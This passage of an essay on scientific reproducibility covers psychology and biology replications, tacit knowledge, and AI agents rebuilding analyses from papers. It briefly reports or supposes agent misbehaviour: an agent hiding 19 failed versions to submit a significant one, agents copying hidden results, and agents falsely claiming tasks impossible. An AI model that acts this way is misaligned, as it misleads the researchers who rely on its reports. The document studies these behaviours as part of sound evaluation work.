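The result for the study of racial attitudes changed even more, but in the wrong direction. The revised protocol moved the study from Italy back to the United States, where the original authors had found the effect, and the correlation went from 0.05 to −0.16 (p = 0.002). If the roommate result is evidence that expert advice helps, this result is stronger evidence that it can hurt. Many Labs 5 also weakens the earlier argument that the racial attitudes finding had survived a move to Italy. The Reproducibility Project replicated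 it there with 180 participants, but Many Labs 5 found no significant effect there with 545.

In the bargaining study, the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.23, the largest increase among the ten studies. But only 119 people took part in the revised version, and the difference between the two protocols was not significant. The team's separate report did find a significant effect under the revised protocol alone, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content from Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. The reports on individual studies used different statistical models from the summary paper, so their conclusions sometimes differ from it. The bargaining study would be worth repeating with many more participants.

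### Why an effect near zero reveals little

Even with expert advice, labs did not reproduce the published results for these ten findings. Hans IJzerman, one of the project's authors, warned against concluding that expertise is irrelevant. In the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due…* (2020), he noted that all ten came from a group of studies that had mostly failed to replicate already, and that perhaps no advice could have improved them. He suggested testing expertise on findings that are known to replicate but need complicated methods.

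The selection could have biased the project's results in either direction. Revision would have helped these studies more than most if the original authors objected because the designs were badly flawed, but less if they objected because they sensed that their findings were fragile.

If an effect is zero under every protocol, all protocols agree, and even a very vague description meets the working definition of sufficient. Such an effect cannot be used to test whether added detail matters, and a weak effect is almost as uninformative. If the correct protocol gives a correlation of 0.30 and a wrong detail halves it, a study needs about 630 people per protocol to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss. The study needs about 39,000 people per protocol if the correct protocol gives 0.04.

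The study of offensive remarks, which the Reproducibility Project had run in Amsterdam, is the most informative of the ten on this question. The original authors had worried that participants elsewhere wouldn't be familiar with affirmative action, so the revised protocol began with a video about it. Together the two protocols showed a significant effect, but the video did not visibly strengthen it. The correlation was 0.15 under the earlier protocol (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.30) and 0.14 under the revised one (−0.08 to 0.34). But with only 276 participants, the study could have missed a substantial difference made by the video.

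The earlier protocols were also a high baseline, because they often already drew on original materials and the original authors' comments. Many Labs 5 therefore shows what further expert review adds to a fairly complete protocol. It can't show how a laboratory would do with only the paper. Many Labs 4 was designed to compare those two situations, but the effect it tried to replicate did not appear in either.

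### The defenders' reply

Defenders of context sensitivity say that the Many Labs projects have often tested the wrong differences. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that few people believe every change of setting matters. An effect depends on specific conditions identified by theory, and comparing online with in-person participants may not test any of those conditions.

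Their main example concerns voting. In two earlier experiments, Bryan and others asked Americans either about "being a voter" or about "voting" in an upcoming election. More people in the first group voted. The explanation was that the noun offers people an identity they want to claim. Gerber and colleagues repeated the study with more than 14 times as many participants and found no effect. But the original experiments took place just before a presidential election and a hard-fought race for governor, while the replication used primary elections, nearly half of them uncontested. People may be less drawn to the identity of a voter when an election is uncontested.

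Gerber's team, which doubted the original effect, later ran a second replication during four elections that were more prominent. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the effect had returned. Their defence has stronger support than most of its kind, because they named the missing condition before the second study and sceptics collected the data.

The example still depends on disputed choices. The second replication began three days before the election, while the original experiments began one day before it. Bryan and colleagues argue that responses from the extra days should not count as a replication. They acknowledge that they are not impartial, and they used two methods of analysis designed to limit the influence of their preferences. The journal later published a correction to the article.

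Their reply is stronger against Many Labs 1 and 2, where the differences between sites had little to do with the theory behind each effect. Many Labs 5 changed the details that the original authors and other experts had identified as important, and the effects stayed small. A defender can still say that the experts overlooked the decisive condition, and Ebersole and colleagues accept that other reviewers might have given better advice. If so, the people best placed to name that condition failed to do so, and the original claim was broader than anyone could justify.

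### Cells and animals

None of the Many Labs projects used cell cultures or laboratory animals, and there are good reasons to expect missing detail to matter more in experiments that do. The psychology teams could usually copy the original questionnaire or video, while the cancer biology team sometimes had to guess how many tumour cells to inject or how long to wait before taking a picture. A less relatable story is unlikely to ruin a psychology experiment completely, but if a laboratory waits until the tumour's glow has faded, the camera may record no tumour even in an animal that has a large one.

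Materials are also harder to standardise in biology. Every site in a psychology study can show its participants the same file, but two laboratories that order the same cell line may receive cells that behave differently. The Brazilian team noted that sites in earlier animal and cell-line projects got different results even with identical protocols. Sites that follow the same complete script may therefore get less consistent results in biology than they did in Many Labs 2.

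Biologists can more easily avoid the problem that spoiled Many Labs 4. They could take a drug already known to kill a certain kind of cell, give some laboratories the full protocol and others only a published summary, and compare the results. Because the drug does work under some conditions, a failure among the laboratories with only the summary would show that the missing details mattered.

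## What a written protocol leaves out

Experiments on cells and animals can go wrong even after researchers have filled every known gap in the written protocol. Before the cancer biology project began its laboratory work, the team wrote full protocols, often with the original authors' help, and outside experts reviewed them. The team still could not run most of the experiments as planned.

### Protocols that changed in the laboratory

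Errington and colleagues judged that only 25 of the 76 experiments the laboratories started needed no changes to test the original finding fairly. The other 51 needed changes, which the team graded as few for 18 experiments, some for 12, moderate for eight, strong for six and extreme for seven.

A small change might be a different concentration of antibody. If too few cells took up the foreign DNA, a laboratory might add a step to isolate the ones that had. In one extreme case, the mice grew no tumours under the registered protocol. The team then changed where it got the tumour cells, when and how it infected them, and how it detected the molecule it was studying.

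The team made all the necessary changes in 21 of the 51 experiments, some of them in 18 and none in 12. Experiments that needed large changes were no less likely to get them than those that needed small ones (correlation 0.01, confidence interval −0.27 to 0.28). In total, 46 experiments either needed no changes or received all of them, so at least four of the 50 completed experiments went ahead without all the changes the team thought they needed.

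One experiment that needed extreme changes tested a drug meant to suppress the cancer gene c-Myc. The protocol was to inject mice with tumour cells that glow when given luciferin, wait until the glow reached a set brightness, and then start the drug. The cells glowed strongly before the injection, and the mice became ill, but the camera detected no light, so the team could not tell when to start the drug. The team then selected the brightest cells and ran a pilot study to find out how long the mice needed to reach the same baseline brightness as in the original experiment. This worked, and the team published the failed attempt and the pilot along with the final experiment.

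The team did not complete an experiment on glioblastoma, a brain tumour, although it graded the necessary changes as only moderate. The original paper claimed that some tumour cells turn into the cells that line blood vessels, and that killing these makes the tumour shrink. To test this, the laboratory had to give tumour cells a gene that would later let it kill only the vessel-lining cells. The protocol required at least 80 per cent of the cells to show the gene before any went into a mouse. The laboratory tried repeatedly, with new cells, new plasmids and changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached 80 per cent. The team stopped because costs kept rising and it saw no solution.

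### Why such a failure leaves the claim untested

Errington and colleagues suggest several explanations for these breakdowns. The original finding may be wrong, either because the cells or animals don't behave as reported or because some unrecognised factor influenced the first experiment. The replication team may have departed from the protocol without noticing, or left out a key step when writing it. Or the result may depend on a condition that the original authors, the replicators and the reviewers all failed to identify.

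The breakdown alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right. In the glioblastoma experiment, the laboratory never got as far as killing the vessel-lining cells, so it could not observe whether a tumour would shrink, and the claim remains untested.

If a model system doesn't behave as the paper described, even with the authors' advice, a reader may still wonder how the original team got its result. Errington and colleagues accept this, but point out that the cause could also be an unknown feature that the system needs to work. The Brazilian laboratories faced similar uncertainty when problems with their cells and animals forced them to depart from protocols they had written themselves.

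### A laser that nobody built from a paper

A protocol may also fail because its writers know how to do something they haven't put into words. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have such tacit knowledge. The best-known evidence for it comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins was looking for a thesis topic in the laboratories of the University of Essex in 1970 when he found a group trying to copy a new type of laser.

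Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes the device as a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when others had managed only about half that. At such pressures, electric current tends to arc through the gas, but the laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to form. It first ran the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970.

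Copying the laser did not require exceptional resources. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of every laboratory in his study about whom they had talked to and what they had learned. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the necessary knowledge by whether its laser worked.

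In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on a web page titled *Collins*, Collins concluded that no scientist had managed to build the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had obtained something crucial through personal contact and discussion. Nobody succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built a working laser.

This shows that the documents available at the time were not enough. A fuller document might have been, since the successful builders may have known details that they could have written down but never did. Collins (2001) counts such details as tacit knowledge too, which he defines as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

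In the 1974 paper, Collins also makes the stronger claim that all knowledge consists partly of rules that may be impossible to formulate. His example is school algebra. A pupil who solves an equation knows that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and the same on Tuesday as on Monday. But x can have different values in different equations, and a capital X may stand for something else. Anyone who tried to list all these rules would end up with something like a list of every use of x so far, and the pupil still couldn't work out from it how to use x next time.

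Collins recommends visits as one remedy, and reports that an experimenter who can't make a measurement work will often succeed after spending time in a laboratory where it works. *The risk of the replication drive*, a commentary, also recommends a visit when e-mails and phone calls have failed. It adds that the drug company Amgen, which confirmed only 11 per cent of the cancer papers it tested, might have confirmed many more if companies had the patience to send people to the original laboratories. That is a guess, and visits would help only with findings that are true.

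### The experimenters' regress

If some of the skill can't be written down, it is hard for anyone else to judge whether a laboratory had enough of it. Collins argued that this can trap scientists in a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can tell from a protocol alone whether a laboratory has the skill to carry it out. The only way to find out is to see whether its experiment works.
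2. An experiment works if it gives the correct result.
3. When scientists disagree about whether an effect exists, they don't yet know the correct result, and they need a working experiment to find out.
4. So they can't know whether the experiment worked until they know whether the effect exists, and they can't know whether the effect exists until they know whether the experiment worked.

*Tacit knowledge and experimental reproduction*, a set of lecture slides on Collins's work, illustrates this problem using the 1970s search for gravitational waves. If a detector recorded nothing, it could mean that there were no waves strong enough to detect or that the detector was poor. Someone who believed in the waves would blame the detector, while a sceptic would say it was a good one.

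The laser builders avoided the regress because everyone agreed that a laser could work and what a working one would do. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between Collins's account of tacit knowledge and his account of the regress. The account of tacit knowledge is realist, since it treats the skill as something that one laboratory has and another lacks. The account of the regress is closer to constructivism, the view that scientists settle what counts as knowledge partly through social agreement.

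One reply is that independent calibration breaks the circle by making the first premise false. A laboratory can demonstrate its skill on a case where the answer is already known. The builders of a gravitational wave detector can put in a pulse of known energy and check whether the detector registers it. If it does, they know it can pick up signals of that strength, whether or not gravitational waves exist. A long run with no detections then begins to count as evidence against the waves' existence.

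The cancer project's checks worked in much the same way. The team set requirements in advance for how brightly the mice had to glow and how many cells had to carry the new gene. The laboratory could check both without knowing whether the drug worked or whether killing those cells would shrink a tumour. The team could therefore tell when an experiment had broken down without first deciding what the result should be.

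But calibration is useful only if the known case is similar enough to the unknown one. A detector that responds to an artificial pulse might miss a real wave of a different shape. It can be hard to judge how similar the two cases need to be, as five American research centres found when they tried to measure the effects of the same drugs.

### One drug protocol in five research centres

In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the usual reasons for disagreement. One centre sent the others cells from the same stock, the same eight drugs, the same supplements for the growth medium and a detailed protocol. The centres then measured how strongly each drug slowed cell growth. Their first estimates of the dose needed to halve the growth rate differed by a factor of up to 200.

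One centre had used a common chemical test instead of counting its cells under a microscope. The test measures ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and the centre treated less ATP as a sign of fewer living cells. This seemed a reasonable substitute, and the published protocol lists such tests as an alternative, with a warning that a drug may change the amount of ATP without changing the number of cells.

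To see whether substituting the chemical test for cell counting mattered, Niepel and colleagues ran both side by side and compared the drugs' maximum effects. They used a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means normal growth, 0 means no growth and negative values mean that cells are being lost. The two tests differed by 0.03 for neratinib but by 0.61 for etoposide. A laboratory that had calibrated the chemical test on neratinib would have concluded that it was as good as counting, and then got the wrong answer for etoposide.

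Another centre did count cells under a microscope, but its image software included dead cells among the living ones and counted some cells with several nuclei more than once. At high doses of two drugs, the first centre consistently found that cells were being lost, while this centre did not. The software's counting rules were as much a part of the method as the dose, but manufacturers often build such rules into the software supplied with a microscope, where the people who write protocols may never see them.

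Results from the same stock of cells at different centres varied more than results from different stocks, although the researchers had expected genetic differences between stocks to matter a good deal. They also had difficulty tracing individual outliers, because "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible". One centre therefore had to study the whole procedure systematically.

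After this work the centres agreed much better, though not as well as repeated measurements in a single centre. Two years after the first experiments, a newly recruited technician at the first centre, who had no experience of these tests, repeated them. The technician's measurements were about as consistent as those of an experienced scientist. The protocol included advice that colleagues often pass on in person, such as leaving the plates on a bench for 20 minutes because vibrating incubator shelves could spread the cells unevenly.

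This result weakens the case that such skills can't be put in writing, but it isn't a clean test. The technician worked in the laboratory that had studied the method, where an experienced scientist was repeating the same measurements. Robots also did some tasks that would otherwise take practice, such as dispensing the drugs.

### Matched mice in three laboratories

Laboratories may get different results for reasons that nobody can identify, even when they match everything they can think of. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek showed this in *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999). They ran six behavioural tests on several inbred strains of mice, and one strain with a disabled gene, in three laboratories at the same time. They carefully matched the apparatus, the procedures and many features of the environment.

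The strains differed markedly in all six behaviours, but so did the results from the three laboratories. According to MacKay and Anholt (2007), the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory for some behaviours: how much the mice moved about, how much more they moved after an injection of cocaine, and how they behaved in the elevated plus maze, the anxiety test that the Brazilian laboratories also used.

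In *Plenary Lecture* (National Research Council, 2004), Crabbe said that such interactions between genes and environment occur even when nobody can identify the exact environmental cause. A more careful author therefore couldn't have solved the problem by adding a line to the protocol. The people running the tests may have handled the mice differently, or the buildings may have differed in sound or smell.

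MacKay and Anholt point out, however, that differences between strains have held up across laboratories and over decades. In a later study by Wahlsten and others, the interactions between strain and laboratory averaged 17 per cent of the main effects for movement and 18 per cent for alcohol preference. A shared protocol may therefore be enough to show whether one strain is more active than another, but not exactly how much more.

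### Three reasons for a missing detail

These cases show that a detail can be missing because nobody thought to write it down, nobody knew it, or it is hard to put into words, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

The original team leaves out some details that it knows or could easily find out, because they seem too obvious or unimportant to mention. One centre, for example, measured ATP instead of counting cells because it thought counting was simple. A replicator can get these details by asking, but only if they know what to ask. A visit can help because the visitor may notice a difference that neither side would have mentioned in an e-mail.

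Other details that affect a result are unknown to everyone. The three mouse laboratories did not know what made their animals behave differently. Asking questions or writing longer methods sections cannot reveal such details, so researchers have to vary the conditions until they find one that changes the result. Niepel and colleagues did this with their cells, and estimate that making such results reproducible adds about 20 per cent to the cost of a large study.

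A person who has a skill may be unable to describe it fully. Under the drug protocol, staff must resuspend the cells "gently". The protocol could have specified the speed and number of strokes, but someone would still have to learn how it feels to do it properly and how to recognise when the cells have clumped. People can teach each other such skills through practice and correction. A laboratory can also give the task to a machine, which removes the need for the skill without anyone having to describe it.

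When an experiment first fails, it is often impossible to tell why. The laser builders may have lacked a fact that someone could have written in one sentence, or a skill that took weeks to learn. In the glioblastoma experiment, the original authors' advice didn't help, which suggests that they had not simply forgotten to mention something. But they may have had a skill they couldn't describe, depended on a condition they didn't know about, or been wrong about the result.

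### When the experiment is a computer program

An experiment that consists entirely of running a program requires little manual skill. A computer carries out only the steps in its code, so anyone who has the complete code has every step. But choosing what to measure and recognising when an output looks wrong still require judgement. Collins's example of algebra concerns this kind of understanding, which the code doesn't contain.

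A program's results may also depend on conditions its author never suspected, such as the version of a software library, the type of processor or the order in which parallel calculations finish. Researchers can preserve some of these conditions without understanding them by packaging the program with the software it needs. Niepel and colleagues concluded that their centres should have processed all images with one such package. But a package can't preserve anything outside it. If the program sends questions to a language model on a company's servers and the company changes the model, the same code may give different answers.

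Rerunning a program also repeats its mistakes, such as counting dead cells as living. To find these mistakes, the researchers could calibrate the image software by running it on pictures in which an expert has already marked the living cells and comparing the counts. The pictures would need to include cells treated with different drugs, because a program that counts healthy cells correctly may still miscount dying ones.

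A written protocol is most likely to omit details that nobody thought to record, especially the reasons for each step. Suppose a program discards every answer shorter than ten words. Its author may have found that short answers were usually errors, copied the rule from an older project, or noticed that the rule improved the result. The code is the same in all three cases, but a reader should trust the result much less in the last. Programmers can explain their reasons in comments, but the program runs without them.

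The final code also doesn't show what its author tried and abandoned. Suppose an AI agent tests 20 versions of an experiment in which there is no real effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving a significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The agent could then submit a significant version and delete the other 19. Anyone who reran the submitted code on the same data would get the same significant result, but they couldn't learn from the code that the other versions had existed.

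## How far AI agents get with a paper's text alone

When an analysis runs entirely on a computer, researchers can measure fairly directly how much its written description leaves out. They give someone the original data without the code, then compare the new numbers with the published ones. Variation between cells or mice can't affect the comparison. Human analysts did this before AI agents, and their results provide a baseline.

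### Human analysts with and without the code

In the reproduction part of SCORE, Miske and colleagues randomly sampled 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. They searched the papers and the web for data and code, then emailed the authors for whatever was missing. They obtained both for 122 papers (20 per cent), only data for 24, only code for 24, and neither for 430 (72 per cent). For 37 papers whose authors supplied no data, the team could get the original sources and rebuild the dataset.

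Analysts assessed 145 papers. They called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15 per cent of the original (or within 0.05 for p-values). Some papers contributed several claims, and each claim counted as a fraction of its paper, so the counts are not whole numbers.

| What the analysts had | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
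|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83.2 | 75% | 88% |
| Data only | 22.1 | 43% | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from sources | 39.7 | 11% | 38% |

Analysts who had only the data wrote new code from the published description, so the middle row is the closest to a test of the text. They reproduced results precisely considerably less often than analysts who also had the code. The drop in approximate agreement may have been smaller, and the confidence intervals for those two rates overlap. Results in the bottom row are much worse because the analysts also had to work out how the original team turned raw sources into a finished dataset, and papers often leave out steps such as merging files or dropping cases.

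Missing code accounts for only part of the drop from 75 to 43 per cent. Code sharing wasn't randomly assigned, and authors who share code may also describe their methods better. Miske and colleagues note that a reproduction can also fail because the analyst makes a mistake or gives up too soon. That can happen with any materials, but analysts who write all the code themselves have more chances to make mistakes.

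### Rebuilding 48 papers from their methods

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the test with AI agents. They chose 48 economics and political science papers. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had already classified all of them as fully reproducible, meaning that people had run the original code on the original data and got the published results. If an agent failed, errors in the published numbers were therefore an unlikely cause. The likely causes were the paper's description of its methods, the agent, or missing data, since the files for some papers were incomplete.

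The test had four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model read each paper and wrote out its methods without any results. Kohler and colleagues also had a model copy the tables and blank out the numbers, and another pick out the data files in their least processed form.
2. **Reimplementation.** An agent received the methods, the blank tables and the data, and wrote a Python program to fill in each table. It was not allowed to open the paper or the original code, or to look for them online.
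3. **Evaluation.** A conventional program compared the new numbers with the published ones, cell by cell.
4. **Explanation.** Where the numbers differed, another agent read the old and new code side by side, described what had caused the difference, and traced it to the paper, the extraction, the agent or missing data.

Kohler and colleagues hid the results because agents had often copied them in early versions of the test. They also searched the agents' logs for forbidden files and checked the programs for numbers that an agent had typed in instead of calculating.

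Most of the comparison concerns regression coefficients, which estimate how much an outcome changes when one variable rises by one unit and the other variables in the model stay fixed. Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The new coefficients had the same sign as the published ones in 75 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the combination, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right in 68 per cent.

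For the best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, over 80 per cent of the coefficients also fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original values. This standard is lenient because it allows for sampling uncertainty, even though the agents used the same sample as the original study. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, any estimate from about 0.02 to 0.18 passes, including some less than a third as large as the published one.

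Agents score lower on stricter measures. The strongest agents matched a little over 40 per cent of coefficients exactly after rounding. At most about a quarter of the tables earned the top grade, which required at least half of the numbers to be within 2 per cent of the originals. All these figures leave out numbers that an agent never produced. The best combination produced 86 per cent of the coefficients it was asked for and got the sign right in 91 per cent of those, which would fall to about 78 per cent if the missing ones counted as wrong.

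Given a paper's text and data, the best agents could usually reproduce the direction of a result and often its rough size, but they rarely reproduced a whole table.

### Two guesses about one code

One paper in the *Economic Journal* required the agents to identify Democrats in a data file that recorded party as a number. The paper didn't specify which number meant which party. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, running Opus 4.6, assumed Democrats were coded as 100. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 assumed they were coded as 200, which matched the original code. OpenCode earned a B for that table and Claude Code a C.

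Suppose a policy raised turnout by 5 percentage points among Democrats and by 1 point among Republicans. An agent that swaps the two parties' codes will report 1 point for Democrats and 5 for Republicans. Its program runs without an error and both figures look plausible, so nothing in the output reveals the mistake. Under the earlier working definition, the description is insufficient for any claim about one party alone, unless being off by 4 points is tolerable.

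The same thing happened with a second paper, where Claude Code treated survey answers A1 and A2 as support for Democrats, while OpenCode correctly chose A4 and A5. A third paper did not specify which version of a test statistic it used. Claude Code used the version its software library offered, while OpenCode reconstructed the right one by hand.

If Kohler and colleagues had tested only OpenCode, they would have had much less reason to notice any of these gaps.

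### Whether the paper or the agent was at fault

Kohler and colleagues traced the largest group of mismatches to papers whose descriptions were incomplete or contradicted the code. Agent errors came second, and they made up a fairly small share for the strongest agents. This seems to be good evidence that published methods are the main obstacle, provided a language model can reliably tell flaws in a paper from agent errors.

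The study checked 53 of the model's findings by hand, all from four short papers, and confirmed 49 as real discrepancies. The model had named the right cause for 33 of these and the wrong one for six, and the checkers were unsure about the other ten. When two people independently reviewed the same 27 findings, they gave the same verdict on the cause for only 13, mostly because one of them answered "unsure" more often. Even someone who has both programs and the paper may be unable to tell whether a discrepancy came from unclear text or careless reading.

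The results also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4 attributed 33 per cent of a set of 334 discrepancies to agent error, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45 per cent of the same set to it. Both shares are below half, so the general finding may well hold, but the exact shares are not very reliable.

The labels can be inconsistent, as one table shows. The original study used a specialised routine to estimate how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, and all seven agents replaced it with something simpler. The judge attributed Claude Code's substitution to a departure from its instructions but attributed similar substitutions by the other six to the paper, even though all seven had received the same extracted description. Counting mismatches can also overstate the number of gaps, since one omission can produce a mismatch for each agent.

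An agent's results can also vary between runs with the same model, text and data. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 of the papers. The grades were fairly stable, with more than 80 per cent of tables moving by one grade at most, but 25 to 32 per cent of individual coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. The agent could have filled a gap in the paper's description differently on each run, but ordinary mistakes could also explain the differences. A single reproduction attempt is therefore weak evidence about whether a description is complete, whether it succeeds or fails.

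Finally, an agent might remember a paper from its training. To check, the team compared grades on five papers published before the models' August 2025 knowledge cutoff with grades on five published after it, and found no significant difference. With only ten papers, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

### Tests in machine learning and the natural sciences

Other researchers have given agents more help than Kohler and colleagues did, or a harder task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a test in which agents had the data and working code. *RECLAIM* (2026) used machine-learning papers and gave the agent whatever the original authors had released. For *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) turned 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the relevant paper.

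*PaperBenchX* (2026) has 93 tasks in fields from antenna design to robotics, and the agent must use each field's simulation software. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) created Replica, a set of 310 tasks. In each task, an agent has an hour to run an experiment and redraw a figure removed from the paper. In both tests, the agents usually generate new data by rerunning the experiment, so most of the tasks are replications in the sense used here.

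| Test | What the agent received | What the testers withheld | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* | Data and working code | Web search | 78.0% of papers fully reproduced |
| *RECLAIM* | The paper and all released files | Nothing that the authors had released | 41% of papers with code, data and trained model; 12% without code |
| Kohler and colleagues | Extracted methods and data | Code, results and the paper itself | 91% of coefficient signs |
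| Ye and colleagues | Paper with key values masked, data, detailed tasks | Code and the masked values | Average score of 22% |
| *PaperBenchX* | Paper with its results, task specification, software | An expert's solution and the scoring criteria | 13.98% of tasks fully reproduced; average partial score of 59.08% |
| Falck and colleagues | Paper without one figure, internet access, part of one graphics processor | The figure and the scoring criteria | Their own agent beat both rivals on 60% of unfamiliar tasks |

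The scores measure different things, so they can't be put on one scale. Asking what a failure in each test would mean is more useful.

#### Failures with complete materials

Agents sometimes fail even when they have working code, and the paper's description does not cause those failures. The social science test included only results that the supplied files could reproduce, yet Claude Code got every result right for 78.0 per cent of the papers and OpenAI's scaffold Codex for 35.8 per cent. Codex hit errors it could not resolve on 27 per cent of the papers.

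The pattern in *RECLAIM* is similar. The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of papers when it had the code, the data and the trained model, 27 per cent when it had to train the model first, and 12 per cent when it had no code. The fall to 12 per cent is a poor measure of what the text lacks, because the agent failed on more than half of the papers even when nothing was missing, and each rate comes from a different group of papers. The agent also ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and several models beat that model's successor in *PaperBenchX*. *RECLAIM* cites Raff (2019), who reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64 per cent) without using the authors' code. He worked on different papers and had far more time, but his result suggests that a good reader can often get much further with the text than these agents did.

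#### Failures despite detailed instructions

Ye and colleagues gave the agents the paper and detailed instructions for every task, so there were fewer gaps to fill. Experts read the logs to see what went wrong. Some agents gave up early and wrongly claimed that a task was impossible or needed too much computation. Others used a simplified method even where the instructions spelled out the full one, or wrote programs that ran out of time or memory. These are mostly weaknesses of the agents.

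The best model Ye and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22 per cent over repeated attempts, but its score rose to 39 per cent when they counted only its best attempts. Every attempt used the same text, so the text did not make the additional successes impossible. The models date from 2025, and their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

*PaperBenchX* tested newer models. The highest-scoring one, GPT-6 Astra, reached the 90 per cent needed for a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks, and no model reached it on 71. For every task, an expert had already built a solution and run it from scratch in the same software, so the agents' failure on a task doesn't mean that the experiment was impossible to rebuild with the tools provided.

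It doesn't quite prove that the paper was clear, either. The expert may have used experience to settle questions the paper left open, and *PaperBenchX* reports no attempt by a second expert to solve the tasks from the agent's materials alone. But two other experts reviewed each task for fairness, and the scoring allowed for valid alternative methods, so hidden gaps are less likely to explain most of the failures.

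The scores for separate stages of the work don't show why the agents failed. Across all AI systems, the agents averaged 63 per cent for setting up the model, 62 per cent for running it and 43 per cent for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. The lower final score may partly reflect earlier mistakes, because a wrong setting sometimes becomes visible only in the final result. On a task about a component that passes light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running the simulation and 41.9 per cent for the final stage. A misread paper, an unstated parameter or a poor analysis of the output could explain the difference.

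#### Results that tolerate gaps

Rates are much higher in some fields. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes an agent that worked through 111 computational physics papers and came within 5 per cent of the published value for 75.8 per cent of 571 claims. Those claims cover only calculations that the agent itself declared would fit its time limit, so they exclude some of the hardest work.

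The subject probably helped too. Many of the claims were about quantities such as lattice constants, the distances at which a crystal's structure repeats. Reasonable settings in standard software tend to give similar values for these, so most gaps in a description are harmless, and it can leave out several settings and still lead to the right answer. The *PaperBenchX* agents also did best in computational materials science, with an average partial score of 84 per cent, against 34 per cent for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces.

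Some of the agent's failures in the physics project were also unrelated to the papers or to the agent's abilities. In early runs, it often wrongly declared that its software could not perform a calculation. The team added two short text files about the software and told the agent to consult them before refusing, which removed much of the problem without a change of model.

#### Failures under a time limit

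Falck and colleagues give each agent one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor, which is often too little for the original experiment. In those cases, the agent has to devise a smaller version that still tests the claim. If the result is poor, the paper may have left something out or the agent may have scaled the experiment down badly, and readers can't tell which from the score.

The score is uncertain because a language model judges each attempt. On tasks chosen because two automatic judges disagreed about them, the main judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts, who held or were working towards doctorates, agreed with each other only a little more, at 0.30, so they evidently differed about what a faithful replication looks like.

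### When a mismatch does point to the paper

A failure is better evidence of a gap in the paper when the agent followed the stated method, repeated runs miss the published value, and nobody can find a fault in the code. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes such a case, in which agents tried to reproduce a 2022 study by Rix and colleagues of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run confirmed the main finding, that stars poor in heavy elements cluster towards the centre. But the selection rule stated in the 2022 study produced nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000.

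The researchers could not recover the published count from the paper and the public data, and at first they could not tell why. The paper might have omitted a selection step, they might have lacked knowledge any specialist in the field would have, or their software might have had a hidden bug. The original authors could presumably settle the question quickly, as original authors did for many questions in the cancer biology project.

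The description was good enough to test whether the stars cluster towards the centre, but these readers could not recover the original star count from it.

### Why a correct result can hide a gap

A successful rebuild is even harder to interpret than a failure, because an agent can fill a gap in the paper correctly without reporting it. Kohler and colleagues gave every agent the same papers and found that the better agents had fewer mismatches traced to the papers. The gaps were the same for every agent, but the better agents more often guessed correctly what the original authors did.

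How much a correct guess says about the description depends on how the agent arrived at it:

- It may know a convention of the field. If any competent reader would know it too, the description was sufficient for those readers.
- It may work out the answer from the data, for example by checking how a well-known politician's party is coded. The text and the data together were then enough, though the text alone wasn't.
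- It may try several options and keep the one that matches a published figure. The match then no longer tests the description, because the agent used the answer to choose the method.
- It may remember the original code from training, or simply be lucky. The result then says nothing about whether another reader could do the same.

OpenCode's success may owe something to the second of these methods. Running GPT-5.4, it got the sign right for 91 per cent of coefficients, compared with 75 per cent for mini-SWE-agent, another scaffold running the same model. OpenCode made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations of model and scaffold, and read many more files. Kohler and colleagues did not vary the effort experimentally, so they can't say how much of its lead came from examining the data more thoroughly.

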